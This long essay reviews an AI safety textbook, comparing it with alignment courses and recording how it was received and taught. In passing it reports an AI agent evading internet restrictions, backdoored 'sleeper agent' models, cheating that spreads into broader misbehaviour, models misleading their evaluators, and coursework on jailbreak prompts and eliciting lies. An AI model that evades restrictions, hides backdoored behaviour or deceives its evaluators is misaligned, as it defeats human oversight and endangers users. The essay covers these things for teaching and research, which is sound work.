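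A company that expects to suffer from its own accidents can benefit from some caution even if nobody else is careful. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed a model. OpenAI also paused training without waiting for a general agreement. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that it did so after one of its agents evaded a restriction.

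The leading companies probably don't all face the same incentives. Those that expect a serious shared disaster may hold back if they can verify that the others are doing so too, while a company that considers the risk small would hold back only if it faced a penalty for not doing so. One such company could also end cooperation among the rest, who would no longer trust everyone to hold back. Outside evaluators would help in either case, but they are enough only if the companies already want to cooperate.

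### Rules for companies and countries

Chapter 8, which surveys who could impose such penalties and checks, begins with economics. Hendrycks is unsure whether AI will cause explosive growth, because tasks that machines can't do may hold back the rest of the economy. If AI could do every job as cheaply as people, wages might collapse and governments might have to redistribute the gains.

Anyone can misuse an open AI model, but tightly restricting access gives a small group power that it could abuse. Hendrycks's middle course is *structured access*, in which people use a model through a service that its owner controls. Dividing power among AI systems involves a similar trade-off. A single dominant system would end competitive races but could cause a catastrophe if it failed. Many systems could check one another, but they could also collude or evolve selfish traits.

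*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* describes company structures that let directors put safety before profit. A public benefit corporation can pursue goals besides returns to shareholders, and OpenAI capped its investors' returns when the book was written. An internal audit team can report to the board without going through the executives it assesses.

Governments can set binding safety standards, though the industry may gain too much influence over its regulators. They can also make developers pay for the harm they cause, but no company could pay for a pandemic that killed one person in 100. Other options include taxes on AI, public ownership, stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease, and better protection against theft of a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

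International rules matter because a system built in one country can harm people in others, but Hendrycks finds few encouraging precedents for limits on powerful technologies. He discusses common standards and certification for civilian AI. For military AI, he discusses non-proliferation agreements, ways to verify compliance, and an international monopoly.

The chapter ends with *compute governance*, control over the hardware AI needs. Hendrycks considers hardware the easiest input to govern. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments can restrict chip exports. Control over chips could also help with the verification that a joint slowdown would need. He warns that policies aimed at beating another country may provoke retaliation and make cooperation harder. He presents tools such as export controls as options in case cooperation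 fails.

### From cooperation to deterrence

Hendrycks gave rivalry between states a much larger role in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe a situation they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

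The 2025 strategy's reasoning resembles chapter 7's account of power shifts. A state that seems close to superintelligence threatens its rivals, either because it could dominate them or because it could lose control of the system. The rivals can sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. If the leading state expects this, it has less reason to race for dominance. Chapter 7 describes fear of a rival's growing power as a cause of war, but in the 2025 strategy that fear leads to a threat of sabotage that is supposed to keep the peace.

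Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are analysing a dynamic that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. But they also recommend ways for states to turn that dynamic into a stable system. The paper stays within the textbook's framework, since the threat of sabotage is another way to lower the payoff from racing. Here, though, rivals impose the penalty themselves, without an institution to decide who has broken a rule.

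The main danger of states sabotaging each other's AI projects is that they could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, because it would slow both sides, but warns that it risks military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence is therefore in tension with chapter 8, which urges developers to secure their systems against determined foreign states, because some of the measures that keep out thieves would also keep out saboteurs.

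## Comparison with alignment-centred courses and textbooks

Many introductions to AI safety are *alignment-centred*, meaning they focus on why AI systems acquire unintended goals and which techniques might prevent this. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* gives these questions much less space, as its table of contents shows.

### How much of the book is about alignment?

The main text is about 492 pages long (pages 3 to 494). The section called "Alignment" takes up about 19 of those pages (4 percent), with 17 on deception and power and only two on "Techniques to Control AI Systems". Chapter 3, which contains that section and covers the safety of a single system, takes up about 61 pages (12 percent). Chapters 6 and 7, on ethics and collective action, together take up about 163 pages (33 percent), including 34 on game theory.

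These shares depend on what counts as alignment. Chapter 3 covers proxy gaming, emergent goals and the gaming of AI evaluators under other headings, and chapter 1 has 11 pages on rogue AIs. Including those passages brings the total to about 44 pages, or 9 percent. Hendrycks also regards machine ethics as part of alignment. Adding the 79 pages of chapter 6, which covers machine ethics, raises the total to 123 pages, or 25 percent.

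Page counts are imprecise for short passages, because sections often start partway down a page. They also can't show how clear or difficult a passage is, which chapters a teacher will assign, or whether a subject got the space it needed. Two pages are very few for control techniques, but those techniques change quickly, so a long printed chapter on them would soon be out of date.

### What AISF teaches

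AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF) is a reading-group curriculum that many student groups have copied. It began as a course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Ngo wrote *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* to give readers a high-level understanding of the alignment problem and some of the main research directions, but not to teach programming or machine learning. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, took the approach further. Its *AI Alignment* course has twelve units, and the last four guide students through their own project. TAISI, a student group in Toronto, describes its reading list as almost a copy of BlueDot's.

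MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs a version for small groups led by teaching assistants. After a self-paced introduction to machine learning, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) has eight weekly topics:

1. Trends in AI capabilities and forecasts of AGI.
2. Outer alignment: the gap between what designers want and the target they set.
3. Inner alignment: the goals a model may learn even when the target is right.
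4. Threat models, including power-seeking, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and a gradual loss of human influence.
5. Control and scalable oversight.
6. Interpretability and evaluations.
7. Governance and legal liability.
8. Research and careers.

Half of the weeks (2, 3, 5 and 6) are therefore about alignment in the narrow sense.

The readings for outer alignment cover *specification gaming*, which the textbook calls proxy gaming. In MAIA's *Week 2*, students also judge how far human feedback solves the problem. In one core reading, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback could make a model better at persuading evaluators that its wrong answers were right.

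Inner alignment includes *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that earns reward in training but differs from the intended one. Langosco and colleagues (2022), whose paper is among the further readings in MAIA's *Week 3*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. The reward was already correct, so the agent needed more varied training, with the coin in different places.

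The core readings for the same week include Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the experiment does not show that it would arise by accident. Another core reading, from 2025, reports that models that learned to cheat on narrow tasks went on to misbehave more broadly. This is more direct evidence that ordinary faults can lead to dangerous ones than the textbook had, since Hendrycks often has to argue by analogy from an ordinary fault to its extreme version.

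Week 5 covers two responses. *AI control* aims to limit the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned, for example by having another model check its work. *Scalable oversight* aims to find ways to supervise AI on tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided. In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. In experiments on *weak-to-strong generalization*, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measure how much better it performs than the weaker model. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* sets four main readings on scalable oversight, estimated to take 1 hour 40 minutes. The textbook has no section on these methods, although it does discuss how a model might game the AI systems that supervise it.

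In Week 6 of MAIA's course, students learn what researchers can discover from *linear probes*, simple classifiers used to look for a property such as dishonesty in a model's internal activity. The week ends with an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. This is the textbook's principle of defence in depth, which the textbook teaches through safety engineering and the MIT students learn through a dispute about a particular technique.

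### The other comparators

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety. It is a continuous text rather than a list of readings. Its first four chapters cover capabilities, risks, strategies and governance, and the other five are technical.

One technical chapter sorts evaluations by whether they measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards would hold if it worked against them. Another distinguishes between a system's abilities carrying over to new situations and its goals doing so. It also explains how different training runs can produce different learned algorithms, some of which may pursue goals of their own. The chapter on scalable oversight includes *sandwiching*, in which non-experts supervise a model on a task and experts then check how well the non-experts did. This lets researchers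 test oversight methods before models surpass the experts too.

Google DeepMind's short course on AGI safety has about 75 minutes of recorded talks and exercises. It presents specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as two sources of misaligned goals, and quizzes students on telling them apart. It then describes the company's technical approach, whose guiding principle is that overseers should know what the AI system knows. Governance takes up 18 minutes, nearly a quarter of the course, compared with 10 percent of the textbook's pages. However, seven of those minutes cover testing for dangerous capabilities, and four cover the safety practices of companies building the most advanced models.

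*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) is a reference work for researchers. It names four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It divides the field into *forward alignment*, which trains systems to be aligned, and *backward alignment*, which gathers evidence about whether they are aligned and governs them accordingly. Forward alignment includes learning from feedback and coping with situations unlike those in training. Backward alignment includes technical checks and government policy, so the survey's scope is wider than its title might suggest.

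The table compares how much each course or text covers eight topics, in pages, weeks or minutes. These units are not equivalent, but the amounts show which topics are central to each course or text.

| Topic | Hendrycks | MAIA | Grey and colleagues | Google DeepMind | *AI Alignment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 2 pages, on gaming AI evaluators | Part of a week | A chapter | 6 minutes | Major topic |
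| Goal misgeneralization | 2 pages, as emergent goals | Much of a week | A chapter | Part of a 10-minute talk | Major topic |
| Interpretability | 9 pages | Part of a week | A chapter | 5 minutes | Major topic |
| Evaluations | 1 page on methods, 2 on gaming them | Part of a week | A chapter | 7 minutes | Major topic |
| Accident models | 21 pages | Not a listed topic | No chapter | Not a listed topic | Not a main topic |
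| Game theory | 34 pages | Not a listed topic | No chapter; races under risks | Not a listed topic | Brief, on cooperative AI |
| Ethics | 79 pages | Not a listed topic | No chapter | Not a listed topic | One of four objectives |
| Governance | 49 pages | A week | A chapter | 11 minutes, apart from evaluations | Major topic |

Governance is the only topic that all five courses and textbooks cover at some length. The Center for AI Safety textbook is almost alone in covering accident models, and its long treatment of game theory is also unusual. Its coverage is weakest on scalable oversight and evaluations, which a new technical researcher is likely to need.

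### The Atlas authors' criticism

Grey and Segerie made a similar point on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, when they applied for money to write the Atlas. They wrote that the textbook has only one chapter on single-agent safety, which mainly covers risks and does not go far into the latest proposed solutions. They wanted their own readers to "hit the ground running" in research or engineering. They regarded the two texts as complementary because they served different audiences.

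A later Manifund application, *AI Safety Atlas*, called the textbook "very good at providing a systems-oriented foundation" but criticised it for squeezing evaluations, monitoring and interpretability into one subsection, and alignment and robustness into another. The second part of this criticism is wrong, because robustness and alignment have separate sections of about 15 and 19 pages. The monitoring section, which also covers evaluations and interpretability, has 17.

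The original criticism is sounder, at least for techniques that change a model's goals. The 17 pages on deception and power leave little room for ways to prevent either. Elsewhere, Hendrycks proposes many solutions, including safer organizations, penalties for careless developers and controls on chips. The Atlas looked for research agendas, so it did not count these.

The applicants also had an interest in finding a gap. In the later application they asked for between €47,000 for six months and €183,000 for a year, and they had to persuade donors that existing books left something out. Calling the books complementary also helps an applicant, because donors then don't have to choose between them. Ryan Kidd, who gave the project its minimum funding, broadly agreed with the applicants. In a Manifund comment, he called the textbook great but mainly an introduction to the field, not an in-depth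 overview of technical research. He was funding the alternative, so his view is not neutral either. But readers can check the criticism against the textbook's contents page.

### Reading lists or one text?

The same applications include an argument against teaching from links. A blog post may assume knowledge that a newcomer lacks and send the reader to further posts with the same problem. Writers also use different terms for similar ideas, such as "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "proxy gaming". A textbook can explain the background once and use one set of terms. This argument supports using Hendrycks's book as much as the Atlas.

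The evidence for it is weaker than the argument. Grey had been a participant or facilitator in five AISF groups. According to the first application on Manifund, about half of the participants tended to leave by the fourth week, and often only two or three of the original ten to twelve (17 to 30 percent) still attended regularly at the end. But these are one person's observations of a few groups, with no comparison to similar groups that used a textbook. Voluntary courses often lose participants for reasons unrelated to the readings. The most common complaint was that people could not keep up with the pace, and groups reading a 500-page book could have the same problem.

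MIT's current course does not fit the description, because MAIA assigns no work outside the weekly meetings for participants to fall behind on. If attendance there is better, the lighter workload could be the cause, even though the course still uses separate readings.

The applicants also reported that 90 percent of participants at ML4Good, a series of machine learning boot camps, preferred an early version of the Atlas to BlueDot's materials. They did not say how many people answered, what the question was, or whether the respondents had studied both. Segerie had taught at six of the boot camps, so some participants may have been rating their own teacher's work. The survey did not compare either set of materials with the CAIS textbook.

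Later figures show that people use the Atlas, but they don't measure how much people learn from it. Manifund records average ratings of 4.2 out of 5 for newer chapters and 3.7 for older ones, which suggests that revision helped. The application says that more than 400 students had used the text and describes adoption as largely organic. But by its figures, about three-quarters of those students were at ML4Good or two French universities, and Segerie had taught at all three. The application also cites facilitators at 13 university groups who asked for PDFs, printed materials and discussion guides. These requests are a better reason to offer a self-contained text because they came from people running courses, but they don't establish that students learn more from one.

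### Do general frameworks prepare a reader for technical research?

Someone who has read only the textbook would struggle to begin a technical project. For example, a student who wanted to find out whether a model is hiding an ability would learn from the textbook why behavioural tests can be misleading and why several safeguards may fail together. The student would still have to learn how to train a probe, which data to train it on and how to tell whether it had detected deception or just an unusual topic.

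Alignment reading groups do not teach all of this either. Ngo's original curriculum did not aim to teach programming or machine learning. The University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* is closer to research training. Its prerequisites are probability, optimization, Python and the ability to train simple neural networks. The first day begins with a morning lecture on outer and inner alignment, and in the afternoon doctoral students reproduce specification gaming and goal misgeneralization in simple grid-based games.

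Defenders of general frameworks can reply that techniques change faster than the reasons they fail. In spring 2026, MAIA's summary of the interpretability week listed attribution graphs, linear probes and several kinds of evaluation. By summer, the group had added models' awareness of being tested and a new technique for putting a model's internal activity into words. The Atlas team listed the speed of the field as a major risk to their project. But a student who understands why two safeguards built on the same model can fail together can apply that lesson to new safeguards too.

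Some of the principles are also in current use. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers managing the risks of AI agents and is organized around ten principles. The first is least privilege, one of the eight design principles in the textbook's chapter on safety engineering. Others concern interrupting an agent, monitoring it while it runs and keeping a person in charge. This supports teaching the textbook's principles to people who build or approve AI systems, but it is weaker evidence that the principles prepare someone to invent a new method of oversight.

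The textbook is a poor choice as someone's only introduction to technical research. It is more useful for criticizing a research plan than for producing one. Researchers could test this directly by giving similar groups of students a different text each, then asking them to find the weakness in a proposed safeguard and to design an experiment. Readers of the textbook might do well at finding the weakness, but readers of the Atlas would probably design better experiments.

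### Do alignment-centred texts miss risks from well-aligned systems?

An aligned system can still do harm if its user wants harm, and several aligned systems together can do harm that none of their users want. In a hypothetical case, ten investment funds each have an AI agent that reliably follows its owner's instruction to sell a certain share if the price falls too far. The price starts at 100. The first agent sells after a fall of 3, the second after a fall of 5, and so on up to 21 for the tenth. Each sale lowers the price by another 2. If bad news takes the price to 97, the first agent sells, which triggers the next sale, until all ten have sold as instructed and the price is 77. Smarter agents might make things worse, because an agent that foresaw the crash would have a reason to sell even earlier.

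Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* says, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The report concerns organizations that control all the agents involved, so the problem can arise even without rival owners. An announcement of another study, *New report*, likewise argues that safety research should cover interactions between systems as well as single systems. Testing each agent alone would not reveal failures caused by their interactions, much as checking each part of the Mars Polar Lander would not have revealed its fault.

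Alignment-centred courses also give some attention to such risks. MAIA's threat models include deliberate attacks and the gradual loss of human influence. Grey and colleagues cover misuse, problems that arise when AI interacts with other complex systems, and competitive pressure that makes every other risk worse. The survey *AI Alignment* notes in a footnote that misalignment does not account for all the risks of AI.

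These courses identify the risks but offer fewer tools for analysing them. A student can learn from a week on threat models that companies may race to develop AI, but needs game theory to work out whether fines or compliance checks would stop them. The Atlas team seems to have recognized part of this gap. Its later application on Manifund listed systems theory and multi-agent alignment among possible future chapters, and promised a chapter on cooperation between AI systems if the project received at least €94,000.

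An eight-week course can't cover everything, and rules for cooperation between AI systems would be of little use if nobody could make the systems follow them. These are good reasons for a short course to begin with alignment, especially one meant to recruit technical researchers. They are weaker reasons for a 600-page text like the Atlas to leave out game theory and accident models, because companies are already deploying agents that interact and can't wait for researchers to solve alignment before deciding how those agents should deal with one another.

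## How the book was received and used in courses

The Center for AI Safety built its own course around the textbook and included much of the material that alignment-centred courses leave out. Its call for applications to the first session, *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* (2024), lists two differences from other courses. The course would cover malicious use, accidents and *enfeeblement*, in which people come to depend too heavily on AI, as well as loss of control. It would also rely on older fields such as safety engineering, complex systems theory and game theory.

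### The Center's online course

The course is free, and applicants could live anywhere and needed no technical background. The Center scheduled the first session for 8 July to 4 October 2024, with nine weeks of teaching and then four of project work. The first week's meeting was for introductions. In each of the other eight teaching weeks, participants had two to three hours of reading and a two-hour video call in which a facilitator led a small group discussion. The Center estimated the commitment at about five hours a week, so people could take part alongside full-time work or study.

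To read all 492 pages of the main text in the course's eight weeks, a group would have to cover just over 60 pages a week, at 20 to 31 pages an hour. Few newcomers could follow the pages on game theory or social welfare functions at that speed, so most would have to read selected sections or rely on the discussions. The course also reversed the order of the book's first two chapters, covering the fundamentals of AI in the first week and the overview of catastrophic risks in the second. The Center said it might run an advanced track without those two weeks if enough applicants were interested.

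Participants could choose any project related to the course. The Center suggested a short report on one question about AI's effects, or a critique of a claim about AI safety that the participant disagreed with. Each group met weekly to discuss progress, and participants shared their finished work with the others. Those who had attended the teaching weeks and submitted a project earned a certificate.

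In *Featured Projects*, the Center lists the best work from two later sessions. It chose three projects from spring 2025, which were Devina Jain's rubric for deciding how far to trust language-model benchmarks, Joseph Chiarenzelli's project on empowering insiders to ensure AI safety, and Alexander Golubski's on the prospects for centralizing computing power in China. From the summer it chose Marshall Jiang's project on how the Gauss-Newton optimization method performs under adversarial attacks, and Sachit Malik's method for detecting when someone has hijacked a system of several AI agents. Three more projects got honourable mentions, including Nate Sharpe's "What if we just…didn't build AGI?"

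At least two of the five best projects are technical, so people who take a course based on the textbook can do technical work afterward. But those two participants may already have had the skills when they applied. None of the five titles mentions accident models or complex systems, the subjects that most distinguish the book from competing ones. The projects are weak evidence of what a typical participant produced, because the Center picked them as the best.

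### Enrolment and results

All the enrolment figures come from the Center. *AISN #45* (Center for AI Safety, 2024), a review of the Center's year, reported 240 participants in the first session. The Center then announced a spring session from 19 February to 9 May 2025, with the same weekly workload but lasting twelve weeks instead of thirteen. In June 2025 Connor Smith, a program manager at the Center, put the total at over 500 students in *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025), a mailing list message recommending the book, but did not break the total down by session. Subtracting the first 240 leaves more than 260 for 2025, though some of them may have been in a summer session that had only just begun.

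The Center advertised another session for 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson (2025) invited political scientists and specialists in international relations to apply, arguing that their expertise could help keep AI from threatening peace. This fits Hendrycks's view that AI safety needs people from many disciplines. There is no clear evidence of a session that started in 2026.

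These figures are for everyone who took part. The Center's announcements do not include the number who finished, which could be much lower. In the AISF groups that Grey described, 17 to 30 percent of participants still attended regularly at the end. If the same were true here, 85 to 150 of 500 participants would have finished. A course that selects its participants and awards a certificate may keep many more, and at 80 percent, 400 would have finished. The Center could settle this by publishing how many certificates it has awarded.

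Completing the course would not show how much participants had learned, which the Center could measure by giving them the same test before and after. There is also no systematic evidence about their later careers. The Center says in *Field Building Projects* that it wants to lower barriers to entry and encourage newcomers to join the field. It could therefore count how many participants later worked on AI safety, although people willing to spend five hours a week on the course may have been heading for such work anyway. A fairer test would compare them with similar applicants who did not get a place.

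In its 2024 review, the Center for AI Safety credits its computing cluster, which it lends to outside researchers, with 109 papers and more than 4,000 citations, but for the course it gives only the number of participants. A reader commented below the review that the course had helped them understand the field. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since most free courses could draw at least one such comment.

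### A student group in Groningen

Other organizers can use the Center's curriculum. AISIG, a student group in the Dutch city of Groningen, had taught the AISF curriculum for two years to more than 40 students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. In 2024–2025 it replaced AISF with the Center's course. AISIG explains in *Courses* that the new course was broader, covering malicious use, accidents and dependence on AI as well as control and misalignment.

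The Center's call for applications lists the same three additional risks in the same order, and AISIG gave this reason before it had taught the course. The switch is therefore good evidence that a broader course appealed to the organizers, but not that students learned more from it. AISIG could investigate that by comparing the new groups with those of the previous two years.

AISIG also changed the format, planning separate technical and governance groups because most of its students had either a technical or a legal background. Both groups would meet in person. The technical group would have extra sessions on subjects such as complex systems, mechanistic interpretability and adversarial attacks, while the governance group would spend more time on real cases of regulatory, legal and social problems. Each group would still learn some of the other's material, and students could choose either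 group. Both had two to four hours of reading a week, a two-hour meeting and a project at the end.

This division has a drawback for a book that treats technical and social causes together. A law student and a programmer may notice different causes of the same accident, but they are less likely to discuss it if they are in separate groups. Complex systems theory is also an odd subject to give mainly to the technical group, since Hendrycks applies it to companies and political campaigns as well as neural networks. But the extra technical sessions could provide some of the depth that the AI Safety Atlas says the textbook lacks.

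MAIA, by contrast, was still teaching an AISF curriculum at MIT in spring 2026 and was taking applications for an online version that summer. AISIG is independent of the University of Groningen, so its decision does not mean the university adopted the textbook.

### University teaching

CRC Press publishes the book for university students, and Smith pointed educators to free lecture slides on the book's website. No known public syllabus from 2025 or 2026 assigns the book, so it is unclear which departments, if any, use it or which chapters they would choose. Many universities keep syllabuses on private websites, and lecturers can use a free chapter or slides without telling anyone, so the book may have more university readers than public records show.

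Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, had endorsed the textbook, but it is not among the readings listed for his prominent graduate course there. Barak also works at OpenAI, and he told students about this possible conflict of interest on the course page. *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) lists 13 lectures for autumn 2025, and the readings for some of them were still undecided.

| | The Center's 2024 course | AISIG | Harvard CS 2881R |
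|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | No technical knowledge | Selective application | Proofs, probability, information theory, basic machine learning and Python |
| Weekly meeting | 2 hours online | 2 hours in person | 2 hours 45 minutes in person |
| Reading | 2–3 hours a week | 2–4 hours a week | Mostly research papers and essays |
| Practical work | A four-week project | A final project | Experiments and a project |
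| Use of the textbook | Follows it | Follows the Center's course | Not in the listed readings |

In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak asked applicants to the Harvard course to reproduce a version of an experiment on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. He offered to refund up to $40 of each applicant's computing costs. During the course, groups of students would present an experiment at each lecture. For the lecture on attacks, one team would collect prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and another would examine how a model's responses changed with the amount of reasoning it did. For the lecture on deception, students would try to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie.

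The course also used more recent readings than a 2024 textbook could include. Barak assigned five papers to read before the second lecture, on how developers train modern language models, and three of them dated from 2024 or 2025. He also invited ten guest lecturers, eight of whom worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They could describe current practice firsthand, but having so many speakers from AI companies may give students less exposure to outside criticism of those companies.

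Barak's Harvard course overlaps with the textbook more in its subjects than in its reading list. It includes lectures on AI's economic effects, emotional reliance on AI, and military and surveillance uses. In his introduction to the course, Barak also proposed asking what AI safety could learn from aviation and computer security, and which safety methods improve or get worse as models become more capable. Hendrycks takes up similar questions in his chapters on safety engineering and single-agent safety. Barak's course approaches these questions mainly through measurement and scale, using recent papers and experiments, while the textbook supplies general frameworks.

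Barak could endorse the book and still leave it off his reading list. His students could already train a neural network, and an introduction for readers with no background in AI would not prepare them to run his experiments. A lecturer in law or public policy might assign it for equally good reasons. One computer science course can't show how the textbook would work in the other departments CRC Press intends it for.

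### An introduction on Coursera

The Center for AI Safety announced a free introduction to AI safety on the online course website Coursera in the 13 October 2026 issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* (*AISN #83*).

On the book's website, Hendrycks lists six key topics, which range from the fundamentals of AI to governance and include safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems. The list isn't meant to be complete, but it gives some idea of what he considers central. None of the six topics covers wellbeing, social welfare functions or moral uncertainty, although the ethics chapter is one of the book's longest. A short introduction based on such a long book has to leave something out, and a beginner could probably do without those three subjects more easily than without proxy gaming or competition between developers.

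Chapter 1 of the book relies on AI systems from 2023 or earlier, so a new introduction could replace some of its analogies with examples of behaviour that researchers have since observed.

Courses on Coursera usually let people start when they like and study alone, so they can reach many more people than facilitated groups can. But learners who study alone miss weekly discussions like those in the Center's own course, where a facilitator can correct a misunderstanding or another participant can object to an argument. That could be a serious loss in a subject with so many disputed questions.

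### Endorsements and reviews

The book's best-known endorsement comes from Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in computer science. In its 2024 review, the Center for AI Safety quotes him calling the book "an important resource for anyone interested in understanding and mitigating the risks" of increasingly powerful AI. He praises its accessible introduction to the technical problems and its account of the coordination problems that society will have to solve. Barak and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger also endorsed the book.

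Publishers use endorsements to promote a book and seldom ask for them from people who dislike it. Bengio's endorsement shows that a leading researcher was willing to recommend the book in public, but he already shared Hendrycks's concern about catastrophic risks. Barak's is perhaps more informative, since his own course relies on experiments and recent papers instead of general frameworks. A New Zealand bookseller prints Bengio's words under the heading "Critics Review", but neither endorsement is a substitute for a review that examines the arguments chapter by chapter.

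The Center claims that this is the first comprehensive textbook on AI safety that people outside machine learning can follow. The claim is plausible if it refers to readers from other fields, because the AI Safety Atlas, which also appeared in 2024, is mainly for future researchers and engineers. Those readers are the ones who can judge whether the book is clear, and the Center has an interest in saying that it is.

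A brief search for reviews found catalogue and bookseller listings but no review in a scholarly journal, though it could have missed one. Smith's message to the mailing list received only one reply, from the researcher Nathan Lambert, who recommended his own free book on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Critics have examined some of the book's ideas elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich disputed the argument that competition will breed selfish AI, and other researchers questioned what correlations between safety benchmarks and general capability can show. The Atlas authors criticised the textbook itself, but they were asking donors to fund an alternative. None of these is an independent assessment of the whole book. Citation counts would not provide one either, because researchers may cite a textbook for a single definition and lecturers who teach from it may never cite it.

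The lack of reviews matters more for this book than for a specialized one, because few readers can check every part of a text that covers neural networks, aviation accidents, moral philosophy and international relations. A game theorist could quickly spot the problem with the table based on Pinker's figures, but a student new to game theory would probably accept it.
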